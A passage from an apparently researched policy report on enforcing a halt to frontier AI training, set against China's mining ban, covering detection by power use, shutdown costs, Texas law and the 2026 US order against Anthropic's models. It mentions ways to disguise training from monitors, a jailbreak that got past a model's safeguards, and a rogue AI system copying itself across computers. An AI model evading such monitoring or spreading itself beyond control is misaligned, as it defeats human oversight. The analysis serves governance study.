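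Knowing where a site is also doesn't reveal who is using it. In Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* locates a data centre with 221 MW of computing hardware and describes its chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". AI developers often rent capacity under secret contracts. Even when the tenant is known, one building may host a training run, a chatbot service and scientific simulations, and the mix can change overnight.

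### Telling training from inference

An inspector who finds a building full of running mining ASICs knows that it is mining cryptocurrency, because the machines have hardly any other use. AI chips have other uses, so finding a building full of them shows only that training is possible there.

A site's electricity use gives outsiders some indication of whether it is training a model. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review for power engineers, describes training as a large and fairly steady load when measured by the hour. Within seconds, though, the site's power can drop to 20–25% of its maximum when much of the equipment falls idle, then recover just as quickly. The load from inference varies more randomly. A steady hourly reading is weak evidence of training, since a long queue of inference jobs could also keep the chips steadily busy.

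A faster meter can pick up the rhythm of the training steps. About once a second, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, and power drops by around 30% during the exchange. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter on the whole site could detect this rhythm. It drifts because each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, and chips slow down when they overheat or a network link is congested. A test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated runs when the rhythm was constant, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore divide the recording into short overlapping frames, score each possible frequency in each frame, and search for the sequence of frequencies with the best total score, with a penalty for sudden jumps.

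The method found at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of recordings in which the main job was inference. It needed a meter that took at least two readings a second. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Combining the evidence over a whole day reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

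But all of this was simulated. The training half of the model follows published measurements, while Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against a real site. They also assumed that one job takes 90% of the computing load, which may not be true of a busy commercial data centre. The meter detects any regular cycle, and batch inference, in which chips work through a long list of queries together, can produce one similar to training's, as can servers that only process users' prompts.

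Measurements inside the building can be more detailed. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because the chip updates the weights, a step that inference lacks. The test used only one chip, and its models were far smaller than those at the frontier. Using the method on 79,000 chips would require either a vast number of probes or a sample of chips that the operator could not predict, and probably inspectors permanently on site.

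Both papers also tested whether operators could disguise their training. Detection mostly still worked, and the most effective disguises made training considerably less efficient. Still, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that classifying workloads by their power use will be difficult against a well-resourced state, and more feasible if inspectors can also see the code temporarily.

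A government enforcing a halt within its own borders can demand logs, read the code and question employees under oath, so it may not need to infer anything from power use. Rival states are less likely to allow each other such access, which is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks, some on the chips, some elsewhere in the building and some relying on personnel.

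Inspectors could use such access to account for all of a site's computing time. The operator would list every job, inspectors would rerun a sample to check the list, and the unexplained time would have to be too short for a forbidden run. The smaller the forbidden run, the more complete the account must be. In a data centre with 500,000 chips like those in the example, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would use 16% of six months' capacity, so inspectors would have to verify more than 84% of the work to rule it out. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have to verify about 99.7%.

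Inspectors could instead restrict what the chips can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limits on the data links between groups of chips as especially promising. For example, a group of 128 chips could keep fast internal links but have a very slow outside connection, which could send text to users but not handle the data exchanges that large-scale training needs. This appears to require physical access and only minor changes to existing technology. If no method were trusted enough, Barnett's last resort is to disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, which would also end the permitted inference on them.

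### Reinforcement learning

Neither power study tested reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task by running inference, the same calculation that answers a user's question. If the task is a programming problem that takes the model an hour, the chips may do a great deal of inference for each adjustment of the weights.

As a result, a training run can physically resemble a chatbot service for much of the time. A detector that looks for the regular steps of ordinary training might miss it. If regulators made the detector more sensitive, it would probably flag more of the batch inference that looks like training. Nobody can tell how large these errors would be without recordings of reinforcement learning at scale.

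What happens to the outputs may then be a clearer sign of what the chips are doing than how much power they use. The same chips are providing a service if the outputs go to customers, and training a model if the outputs are scored by a program and the scores are used to update the weights. An inspector with access to the code and data flows could probably tell which is happening, but could not tell from satellite images or a power meter at the gate.

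Barnett and colleagues list restricting training, inference and post-training (the stages after the first long pass through the data) as three separate capacities a government might need. Barnett also warns that the sharp distinction between training and inference may not last. If it doesn't, a halt that still allows inference will be harder to police, even if the buildings are easy to find.

### Defining the banned activity

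A law against mining can define it in one sentence as computing proof-of-work puzzles in return for coins. Some cases are marginal, such as mining on graphics cards that have other uses, but a machine is either mining or not. China's provinces worded their orders differently, but they didn't have to set a threshold for how much mining to allow.

A halt usually has to separate banned training runs from permitted ones. Most proposals do this with a limit on FLOP, which is objective and which a regulator can apply before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour this approach for those reasons, but accept that better methods will soon make any fixed number out of date. They suggest that an expert panel lower the limit whenever developers reach a given level of performance with less computation. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already revise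 such thresholds without going back to the full parliament. Mining regulators don't need a panel like this, because more efficient machines don't change which computations count as mining.

A total also needs rules about what to count. A developer may train a model for months, discard part of the work, use an older model to write training data, and finish with reinforcement learning. If the law leaves out the inference that generates attempts during reinforcement learning, a large part of the run may not count. If it includes all inference that later improves a model, it may cover an ordinary chatbot whose conversations become training data. Lawyers could settle these questions, but inspectors would then have to reconstruct each model's history, because they could not tell from a single visit to a data centre how many operations went into the model.

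The alternative is to regulate hardware by requiring supervision of any cluster above a certain capacity, whatever it is doing. This would recover much of the simplicity of a mining ban, since inspectors can count chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 10²⁰ operations a second as a typical threshold in such proposals. Measured by peak 8-bit speed, that is about 50,000 H100s, which could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in less than six days at the practical rate used above. To prevent any unsupervised cluster from completing such a run within a year, the threshold would have to be about 800 H100s. A cluster of that size draws roughly a megawatt, so regulators would again be looking for sites no bigger than many mines.

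## What a power cut would stop at a mine and at an AI data centre

Once inspectors find a site, they have to stop its machines. Cutting the electricity stops both mining chips and AI chips, but at an AI site it would cost far more and could harm many people who have nothing to do with the training run.

### Why a power cut suited mining

A power cut at a cryptocurrency mine stops only mining. All the machines do the same banned work, so an official can switch off the whole building without interrupting anything permitted. The mine loses the income it would have earned during the outage but keeps what it has already earned. Some mines host machines for paying customers, but those customers also lose only the coins they would have mined.

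The Bitcoin network adjusts to the loss automatically. Every 2,016 blocks, the software resets the puzzle's difficulty so that blocks arrive every ten minutes on average (BTC Mining Markets, *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760*, 2026). A sudden 38% fall in hashrate, the size of the June 2021 drop, would lengthen the average to about 16 minutes, and the next reset would come within 23 days. Until then, users would wait longer for transactions, but none would lose access to the currency. After the reset, the network would issue as many coins per day as before, so miners elsewhere would collect the income that the disconnected mines had lost.

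A more recent shutdown also did little harm to users. The investment firm VanEck (2025) cited news that miners in Xinjiang had switched off 1.3 GW late that year under government scrutiny. That is more power than the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's ranking has. The Bitcoin network's average hashrate fell by 4% over the month, probably in part because Bitcoin prices were low.

### The value of a lost day

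Miners measure their income by hashprice, the revenue that one petahash per second (PH/s, a million billion guesses a second) earns in a day. It was about $25.7 on 30 November 2026, according to CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026). The efficiency of a mining machine is the energy it needs for a trillion guesses, in joules per terahash (J/TH). One megawatt is a million joules a second, so at an efficiency of *e* J/TH it supports 1,000/*e* PH/s, and

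daily revenue per megawatt = (1,000 / *e*) × hashprice

The best mining machines use 9 to 12 joules per terahash (J/TH), according to COINTURK's *Bitcoin ağ gücü 1 ZH seviyesine çıkarak yeniden yükselişe geçti* (2026). At 10 J/TH, a mine can run 100 PH/s on one megawatt and earn about $2,570 a day. In October, when hashprice (daily revenue per PH/s) was near $37, it would have earned $3,700 a day.

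Even this overstates the loss, because a mine without power has no electricity bill. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a megawatt of power costs $1,920 a day, leaving the owner about $650. A machine that needs 20 J/TH would lose money at these prices, so its owner would be better off without power. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a law firm's summary, describes rules under which Texas utilities can disconnect large new customers in an emergency. Such a disconnection would do little financial harm to an unprofitable mine.

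For AI, revenue per megawatt depends on whether the operator also supplies the chips. Core Scientific, an American mining company that now mainly rents space to AI firms, supplies buildings, power and cooling but not the chips, an arrangement known as colocation. At the end of September 2026 it was billing customers for 485 MW, which it equates to more than $700 million a year (Core Scientific, 2026). That is about $4,000 per megawatt per day, only 50% more than mining earns.

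IREN, another former mining company, also supplies the chips. *IREN Aktie* (2026), a German stock-market report, describes a five-year contract with an AI research company worth about $22 million per megawatt each year, or $60,000 per megawatt each day.

| Use of one megawatt | Revenue per day | Date of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Mining at 10 J/TH | $2,570 | 30 November 2026 |
| Building, power and cooling for a tenant's AI chips | about $4,000 | 30 September 2026 |
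| AI computing, chips included | about $60,000 | Autumn 2026 |

The last figure is about 23 times the first. Subtracting the cost of electricity, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, raises the ratio to about 90, because power is a small part of the price of AI computing. IREN's contract is a single deal and may be unusually expensive. But even at $2 an hour per H100, a megawatt of H100s drawing 1.4 kW each would bring in about $34,000 a day, 13 times as much as mining.

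In 2021, each block paid twice as many coins and the network was about a sixth of its present size, so a petahash earned much more, but the machines of the time used several times as much electricity per petahash. Even if a megawatt of mining earned three times as much then as in November 2026, it would have earned only an eighth of what IREN's AI contract brings in per megawatt.

IREN and Core Scientific are shifting from mining to AI, although both already had power connections and could have continued mining. Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln in first* (2026) reports that IREN's revenue from AI computing rose from $71 million to $200 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million. Core Scientific plans to stop mining altogether by December 2026 and is giving the power to its AI customers,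 according to CryptoPotato's *Core Scientific to Exit Bitcoin Mining by 2027* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Core Scientific's AI Business Now Accounts For 92% Of Its Total Revenue* (2026) reports that colocation made up 18% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 92% a year later.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a government would destroy by stopping a training run, because a run earns nothing until the model is finished, and if the government is right that the model is dangerous, losing it is a benefit. The rental price is roughly what someone will pay to use the chips, so it indicates how much a developer gains by keeping them busy. A developer still allowed to run inference could recover some of the loss by moving the idle chips to that work, whereas the owner of a mining ASIC has no comparable option.

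### The capital at stake

Mining machines are cheap for the power they consume. BlocksBridge, a consultancy cited in Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026), estimated that listed mining companies had taken about $1.5 billion of hardware out of use and that their hashrate had fallen by 23%. COINTURK puts these companies' share at 35–40% of a network of about 1,000 EH/s, so the unused hardware accounts for roughly 80 to 90 EH/s. At that price, a gigawatt of machines would cost between $1 billion and $2 billion, depending on their efficiency.

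A gigawatt would supply about 714,000 AI chips at 1.4 kW each. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $21 billion, before the buildings, networks and power equipment. This cost shouldn't be added to the lost revenue, because that revenue would have paid for the chips. It matters most in a long halt, when the hardware ages without earning anything and its owners still have to repay their loans. IREN had $10.2 billion of debt at the end of September 2026, and it spent about $5 billion on new equipment and construction in that quarter, according to IBTimes AU's *IREN Stock Rebounds 23% From 52-Week Low* (2026).

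Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined $725 billion or so in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Not all of that is for AI, but it is far more than Bitcoin miners earn. Miners worldwide earned $28.5 million a day in July 2026, according to VanEck (2026), or about $10 billion a year. At the rate in IREN's contract, a single AI site of about 470 MW would earn as much as all Bitcoin miners combined.

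### Harm to other users

A training run can share its building and power feed with AI services that millions of people use, so disconnecting the substation stops both. A hospital could lose the model it uses to write up patients' notes, a bank the model it uses to check payments, and a government office the model it uses to sort applications, though none of them is involved in the training run.

How badly a power cut disrupts an AI service depends on spare capacity elsewhere. Suppose a provider has ten equal sites, each 85% busy. If one goes dark, the other nine can take over its work, but if two go dark, the remaining eight can't absorb it all. An emergency cut at a single site might therefore cause little more than slow responses, if the service's software and data are already at the other sites. A national halt enforced by cutting power would shut down many sites at once, leaving nowhere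 to move the work.

The interruption also does more harm as organisations give up the older methods that AI replaced. In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues recommend fail-safes for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a misbehaving AI system can't set off a chain of failures. Similar fail-safes would presumably also help when an AI service suddenly disappears. The mining bans involved no comparable preparation, because no hospital or power grid depended on a mine's output.

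### Backup power

Cutting the grid supply may also fail to stop the training. Large data centres usually have backup generators and batteries to keep services running during a blackout. If the generators can carry the whole load, the training run could continue until the fuel runs out, and fuel deliveries could extend it. A site with its own power station might not depend on the utility at all.

If an AI data centre has backup generators, the authorities would also have to order the operator to switch them off, or send people to do it. That removes the main advantage of a power cut, which is that the government can act through the utility without the operator's cooperation. A mine has much less reason to pay for backup power, since a few hours without electricity cost it little.

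Backup power could help a government that wanted to stop training without cutting off the site's other users. If the generators can supply only part of the site, the operator could keep the most important services running and let the training stop. But the operator would decide what to keep running unless the order specified which machines to shut down.

### Narrower ways to stop a run

The simplest narrow measure is an order to end the job. Data centres use scheduling software to assign work to chips, and an engineer with the right permissions can use it to stop one run while the rest of the site continues. This takes minutes and needs no new technology. The order depends on the operator obeying, and inspectors need some way to confirm that the same job hasn't restarted under another name.

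Instead of cutting power to the whole site, inspectors could disconnect particular servers, or only the fast links between them. Cutting the links would stop the training run, but small groups of chips could keep serving users. To do this well, inspectors need a map of the site showing which machines the run is using, and probably help from the site's staff. Otherwise, they might disconnect a service that a hospital uses while the training continues.

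Barnett and colleagues grade the technical readiness of such measures from low, where not even a working prototype exists, to high, where no technological hurdle remains. They give the high grade to controls installed at the data centre, including switches for shutting off chips, limits on data links, and identifying workloads from outside measurements. The grade suits the first two better than the third, because workloads that a well-resourced state wanted to hide would be hard to identify.

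Controls built into the chips could be faster and more precise, but they get the low grade. In one design, a secure processor beside each AI chip would decide which other chips it could communicate with. It could also save a copy of the chip's memory so inspectors could check what the chip had been doing. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Fitting it to hundreds of thousands of chips would take longer. A remote shutdown feature would also give hackers and hostile states a valuable target, since whoever controlled it could disable a country's AI services.

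Software controls also get the low grade, and Barnett and colleagues warn that operators may evade them more easily. Chips designed only for inference get a medium grade, meaning they would need significant work before use. In the long run, these chips would make a power cut less necessary, because a site full of them couldn't train models efficiently, but they wouldn't affect chips already installed.

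| Measure | What else stops | Readiness | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the operator to end the job | Nothing | Available now | Minutes, if the operator obeys |
| Unplug servers or their fast links | Other work on those machines | Available now | Hours, with a map of the site |
| Cut all power to the site | Every service in the building | Available now | Seconds for the grid, longer for generators |
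| Use a control built into the chips | Other work on those chips | No working prototype in 2025 | Perhaps seconds, once installed |

The speeds are rough estimates, but they suggest that for one known run, ordering a cooperative company to stop is better than cutting its power in almost every respect. A power cut is more useful as a threat against a company that refuses. In mining bans, the government could cut the power first because it had no reason to spare anything in the building.

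Training is still easier to switch off than some other AI activities. The emergency appendix mainly covers a system that is already acting harmfully, perhaps with copies running on many machines. Investigators might trace it through its internet addresses, and stricter identity checks at cloud companies and banks might keep it from acquiring more computers. If it had spread to personal computers, finding every copy could be effectively impossible. The appendix's other options include shutting down parts of the power grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics across a wide area, but it isn't clear that these would work. Stopping an ordinary training run doesn't require such extreme measures because the run is confined to known buildings, which is one reason to intervene before a dangerous model is finished.

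### The Texas disconnection law

Texas has shown that a state can require the physical means to cut power to a data centre. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, enacted in 2025, requires utilities to have a procedure for curtailing certain large customers during firm load shed, the controlled blackouts that a grid operator orders when supply can't meet demand. Utilities must install any equipment the procedure needs before the customer connects.

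This duty applies to customers who take power at transmission voltage, the high voltage used for long-distance lines, and who connect after 31 December 2025. It exempts critical natural gas facilities and industrial customers that Texas law classes as critical loads, and it sets no minimum size in megawatts. Butler Snow reads it as covering all other new loads at transmission voltage, and Utility Dive, a trade publication, includes data centres among them. The utility must also confer with the customer, as far as feasible, to coordinate the load reduction.

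The law also covers backup power at sites with new or expanded connections above 75 MW, a threshold that the state's utility commission may lower. Owners must disclose any backup generators that can meet at least half of the site's demand. In a severe shortage, after nearly all the reserves available through the market are in use, the grid operator can have the utility require such a site to run its generators or reduce its load. A separate, voluntary scheme pays customers with at least 75 MW of demand to cut back during an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

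The 110 MW training cluster described earlier would exceed the 75 MW threshold. But a 2.2 MW site, large enough for a six-month run at the limit in Casar's bill, would fall far below it. The smaller site would probably also connect at a lower voltage, so the curtailment rule would not cover it either.

The law regulates electricity and gives nobody the power to disconnect a site because of what its chips are computing. A data centre can meet the grid operator's needs by switching to its generators and continue its training run. Disconnection also ends when the emergency does, and sites connected before 2026 are exempt from the curtailment rule. Still, the legislature made the ability to disconnect a condition of receiving power without having to decide which models are dangerous or distinguish training from inference. Another state could require the same equipment now and decide in a later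 law when to use it on AI.

### Few switches, each costly to use

Frontier training is so concentrated that a government would need to cut power to far fewer sites to stop it than to stop mining. A gigawatt of mining might be spread over a hundred 10 MW farms, each with its own owner and power connection, while a gigawatt of AI computing can sit on a single campus. Orders to a hundred farms might take weeks to deliver and enforce, and some farms would probably escape. Officials could prepare for the single AI site in advance and send a team to watch it switch off.

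But each power cut does more damage at an AI data centre than at a mine. At the prices above, a day without power costs a 10 MW mine about $26,000 in revenue and a one-gigawatt AI site about $60 million. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, $100 million of damage would be one mark of a serious incident. Shutting down the whole AI site would cost that much in less than two days, without counting the harm to its users.

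The high cost also makes mistakes more serious. Officials who wrongly disconnect a mine can restore the power the next day and perhaps pay modest compensation, but wrongly disconnecting a large AI site may cause a national scandal. They will therefore want better evidence before they cut power to an AI site, and gathering it takes time.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence a government might reasonably want. Let *p* be the probability that a site is running a dangerous training run, *H* the harm that stopping it would prevent, and *L* the loss from cutting the power. The cut is worthwhile if

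*p* × *H* > *L*, or *p* > *L* / *H*

Two days without power at the one-gigawatt site would cost about $120 million. If the training run could do $1 billion of harm, the government should cut the power only when the probability of that harm is above 12%. If the run could do $100 billion of harm, the threshold falls to 0.12%. People who agree on the cost of a power cut may therefore disagree about whether to order one because they disagree about how dangerous the model is. Officials may also give more weight to a certain, visible loss than to one that might never have happened.

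Narrower measures lower *L*, so they make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. If inspectors can stop a suspicious job for an hour while they examine it, and the rest of the site continues, a false alarm costs very little. For AI, investing in precise ways to stop a run may therefore contribute more to the speed of a halt than a faster power cut would. Mining regulators gained almost nothing from precision, because even the blunt measure was cheap. (The companies' ability to contest an order is a separate obstacle, as is the ease of restarting from a checkpoint.)

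### Lawful uses of the same chips

Some critics of controls on AI chips object that they burden a lot of lawful work to stop a small amount of dangerous work. Uranium, which supporters of controls often cite because governments have regulated it for decades, has only two large-scale uses, weapons and electricity, and a government can control the fuel without watching what people do with the electricity. AI chips, by contrast, have countless uses in science and business as well as in training models. To permit most of these and forbid one, the authorities have to inspect the computing itself, which may expose private data and trade secrets. Whoever runs that system would also hold considerable power over everyone who depends on the chips.

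One reply is that a halt can end only new training above the limit and let the hospital and the bank keep using the models they already have. Barnett and colleagues hope that ordinary consumer computers could also be exempt. If a government used only narrow measures against known training runs, most people might notice only that better models had stopped arriving.

The reply answers the complaint about lost services better than the one about intrusion. A government can cut all the power at a site without knowing what each chip is doing, but to spare inference it has to tell inference from training, which requires some access to lawful users' work. Limits on data links may be a reasonable compromise, since inspectors can check the wiring without reading the data, but an operator would have to rearrange parts of the site and give up some legitimate work that needs fast links, a trade-off that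 a mining ban doesn't involve.

Barnett and colleagues also suggest a moratorium on producing new AI chips, which would leave every existing service running and wouldn't require anyone to inspect private computing. Dozens of highly advanced factories make the chips, and rival states could verify fairly easily that production had stopped. A moratorium might considerably slow the growth of future training, but it wouldn't stop a run already under way on chips developers own.

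## Political power, law and the state's own interest

A government that can find a training site and switch it off still has to issue the order and keep it in force. This may be harder with AI than with mining, partly because AI companies seem more powerful than miners were. A powerful company can persuade officials not to act, or ask a court to block them if they do. It may not need to do either if the state itself wants the activity to continue.

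### What miners could do

China's miners had support in local government, partly because they bought power that some provinces struggled to sell elsewhere. In 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for taking bribes and for abuses of power that included supporting a mining company. Local support may also explain the lenient early enforcement that George and colleagues suspected in Sichuan. But no one powerful in Beijing seems to have defended mining in 2021, and local officials couldn't protect it once the State Council committee had come out against it.

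American miners did better against a much milder measure. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the statistical agency of the U.S. Department of Energy, told commercial miners to report their electricity use. It used an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public comment period. The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued in a federal court in Texas on 22 February. The judge in *Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy* suspended the survey the next day, finding that the agency had probably not shown an emergency. On 1 March the two sides filed an agreement in which the agency dropped the survey and promised to destroy any answers it had received.

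Within eight days of suing, American miners had stopped the government from even surveying them. The victory was narrow, because the judge objected to the agency's shortcut and the agency could still propose a new survey with a normal comment period. Still, it means that China's miners were weak at least partly because they were in China. Comparing them with American AI companies therefore mixes a difference between industries with a difference between legal systems. A Chinese AI company might have little more protection from a determined central government than the miners had. China already restricts its major AI companies, generally before they release a model, according to an AFP report in Japan Today.

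### Money, markets and dependence

AI companies spend heavily on American politics. Federal disclosures for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising about $125 million that year to support candidates who favour light regulation. But in February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more safeguards.

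The economy's exposure to AI may protect AI companies more than lobbying does. The largest technology companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Anthropic was worth more than $900 billion when it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. A halt that lowered such valuations would hurt many shareholders, and officials can foresee that without being lobbied.

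Barnett classes company influence as reversible and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and thinks each makes the other worse. A government could limit campaign spending by law, but it couldn't quickly return a hospital or a bank to the methods it used before AI. Society never depended much on cryptocurrency mining in this way, but if Barnett is right, an order to halt AI training becomes politically harder to issue each year, even if lobbying budgets stay flat.

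A wealthy company can also keep operating after the government issues an order, by paying the fines. At $2 an hour per H100, a one-gigawatt AI site brings in about $34 million a day, so its operator could pay the $20 million daily fine in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act out of revenue. A 10 MW mine's revenue of $26,000 a day wouldn't cover even a $200,000 daily fine. To make a large AI company obey, a government probably needs to threaten something worse than a fine, such as prosecuting its managers.

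### The order to Anthropic

The best evidence on whether a powerful AI company will obey the government comes from the American order of June 2026, which concerned two Anthropic models. Mythos 5 was available only to a few partners, while Fable 5, a version with added safeguards against misuse, had been released to the public earlier that week. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a researcher at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive told the government about it. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing.

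An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said officials had first tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release. The Commerce Department then sent a letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement applied immediately and "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

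The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Reddie remarks in passing that the withdrawal may also have served a political purpose. That would make some sense, since it gave every American customer a reason to complain about the order.

Anthropic obeyed the government's directive but disputed the grounds. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and the government's evidence as only verbal. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model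 deployments".

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a very different account from David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Outsiders had no good way to decide between the two accounts because neither side had released the full evidence.

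Access returned in stages. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that all the restrictions ended on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. Lutnick wrote in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

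Critics of the order included people who usually disagree about AI regulation. Martin Varsavsky, an entrepreneur, thought it put every company that builds frontier models at the government's mercy. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused the order's defenders of intellectual dishonesty because they had attacked the Biden administration for regulating AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants more regulation, objected to making such decisions impulsively or out of political favouritism. The order's defenders included Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen.

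### How much the company's obedience proves

The order is a serious counter-example to the view that AI companies are too powerful to stop. A company worth more than $900 billion turned down a request, then obeyed a binding letter the same evening, before any court had ruled on its legality. A company's influence seems to matter most before a government commits itself. After that, a company with offices, bank accounts and managers in the country has a lot to lose by refusing.

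Anthropic also gave up fairly little by obeying. It kept its other models on sale, believed the order was a misunderstanding, and was soon in talks to end it. The order did not stop it from training its next model on the same chips. A company ordered to stop training for a year would have much more reason to fight, because its competitors would move ahead unless the order covered them too.

Anthropic also had unusually little support in the administration. The government had terminated its contracts with the company, and in February the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable abilities. The government might have hesitated to send such a letter to a company whose models its agencies relied on.

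Anthropic could also fight in court. It sued over the Pentagon's designation, and in late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished it for criticism, as NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports. The ruling came six months after the dispute began, and the government was expected to contest it. The Texas miners got their restraining order in a day. How quickly a court acts depends on what a company asks for and how strong its case looks at the start, so an AI company facing a training halt could plausibly get a hearing as quickly as the miners did.

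The June order also led one of Anthropic's customers to sue the US government. Legion, an American legal software company that employs Canadian developers, filed the suit on 23 June over its loss of Fable 5. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Even if a developer accepts an order because it wants to protect its relations with the government, thousands of customers may each have grounds to sue. A halt confined to training would give them a weaker case, since they would keep the models they already use. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Legion dropped its suit after the restrictions ended, so the court never decided whether the order was legal.

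It's hard to know whether the order would have held for longer. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. By that account, the order ended roughly when planned. Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. If so, part of the pressure to end the order came from the state's own interests, and that pressure would be much stronger in a halt that covered every developer.

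### The disputed use of export law

Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, which cites two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The department's export regulations let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence for exports that might help the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Such letters take effect without public consultation, and the department had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

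Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet exports anything. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

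The government's best reply is that access lets a foreign rival copy part of the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework "facially plausible". He thinks a model's answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon could itself count as controlled technology. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter covered whole models and mentioned no particular answers.

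The order's reach is also a weak point. The military intelligence provision applies to certain countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that.

Export law would be even harder to use against a training run. A run inside the United States sends nothing abroad, so it involves no obvious export. The closest thing to an export is a foreign employee's work with the weights, which fits export law better than a customer's use of the model does, according to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay. An order limited to weights could therefore remove part of the team from a run. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, suggested that applying a rule like the June order to every company might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them. This is probably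 too strong, since citizens and permanent residents could continue the work. Rozenshtein points out that the order could also remove the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### Other powers that might reach training

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, is a more obvious candidate because it applies to domestic industry. For national defence, it lets the president allocate resources and make companies put certain contracts first. In principle, ordering a company to give defence work priority on its chips could displace a training run. The Mercatus Center, a research centre, explains that the Act's reach depends on how it defines "national defense". The definition includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a president could argue that a model able to attack power grids falls within it.

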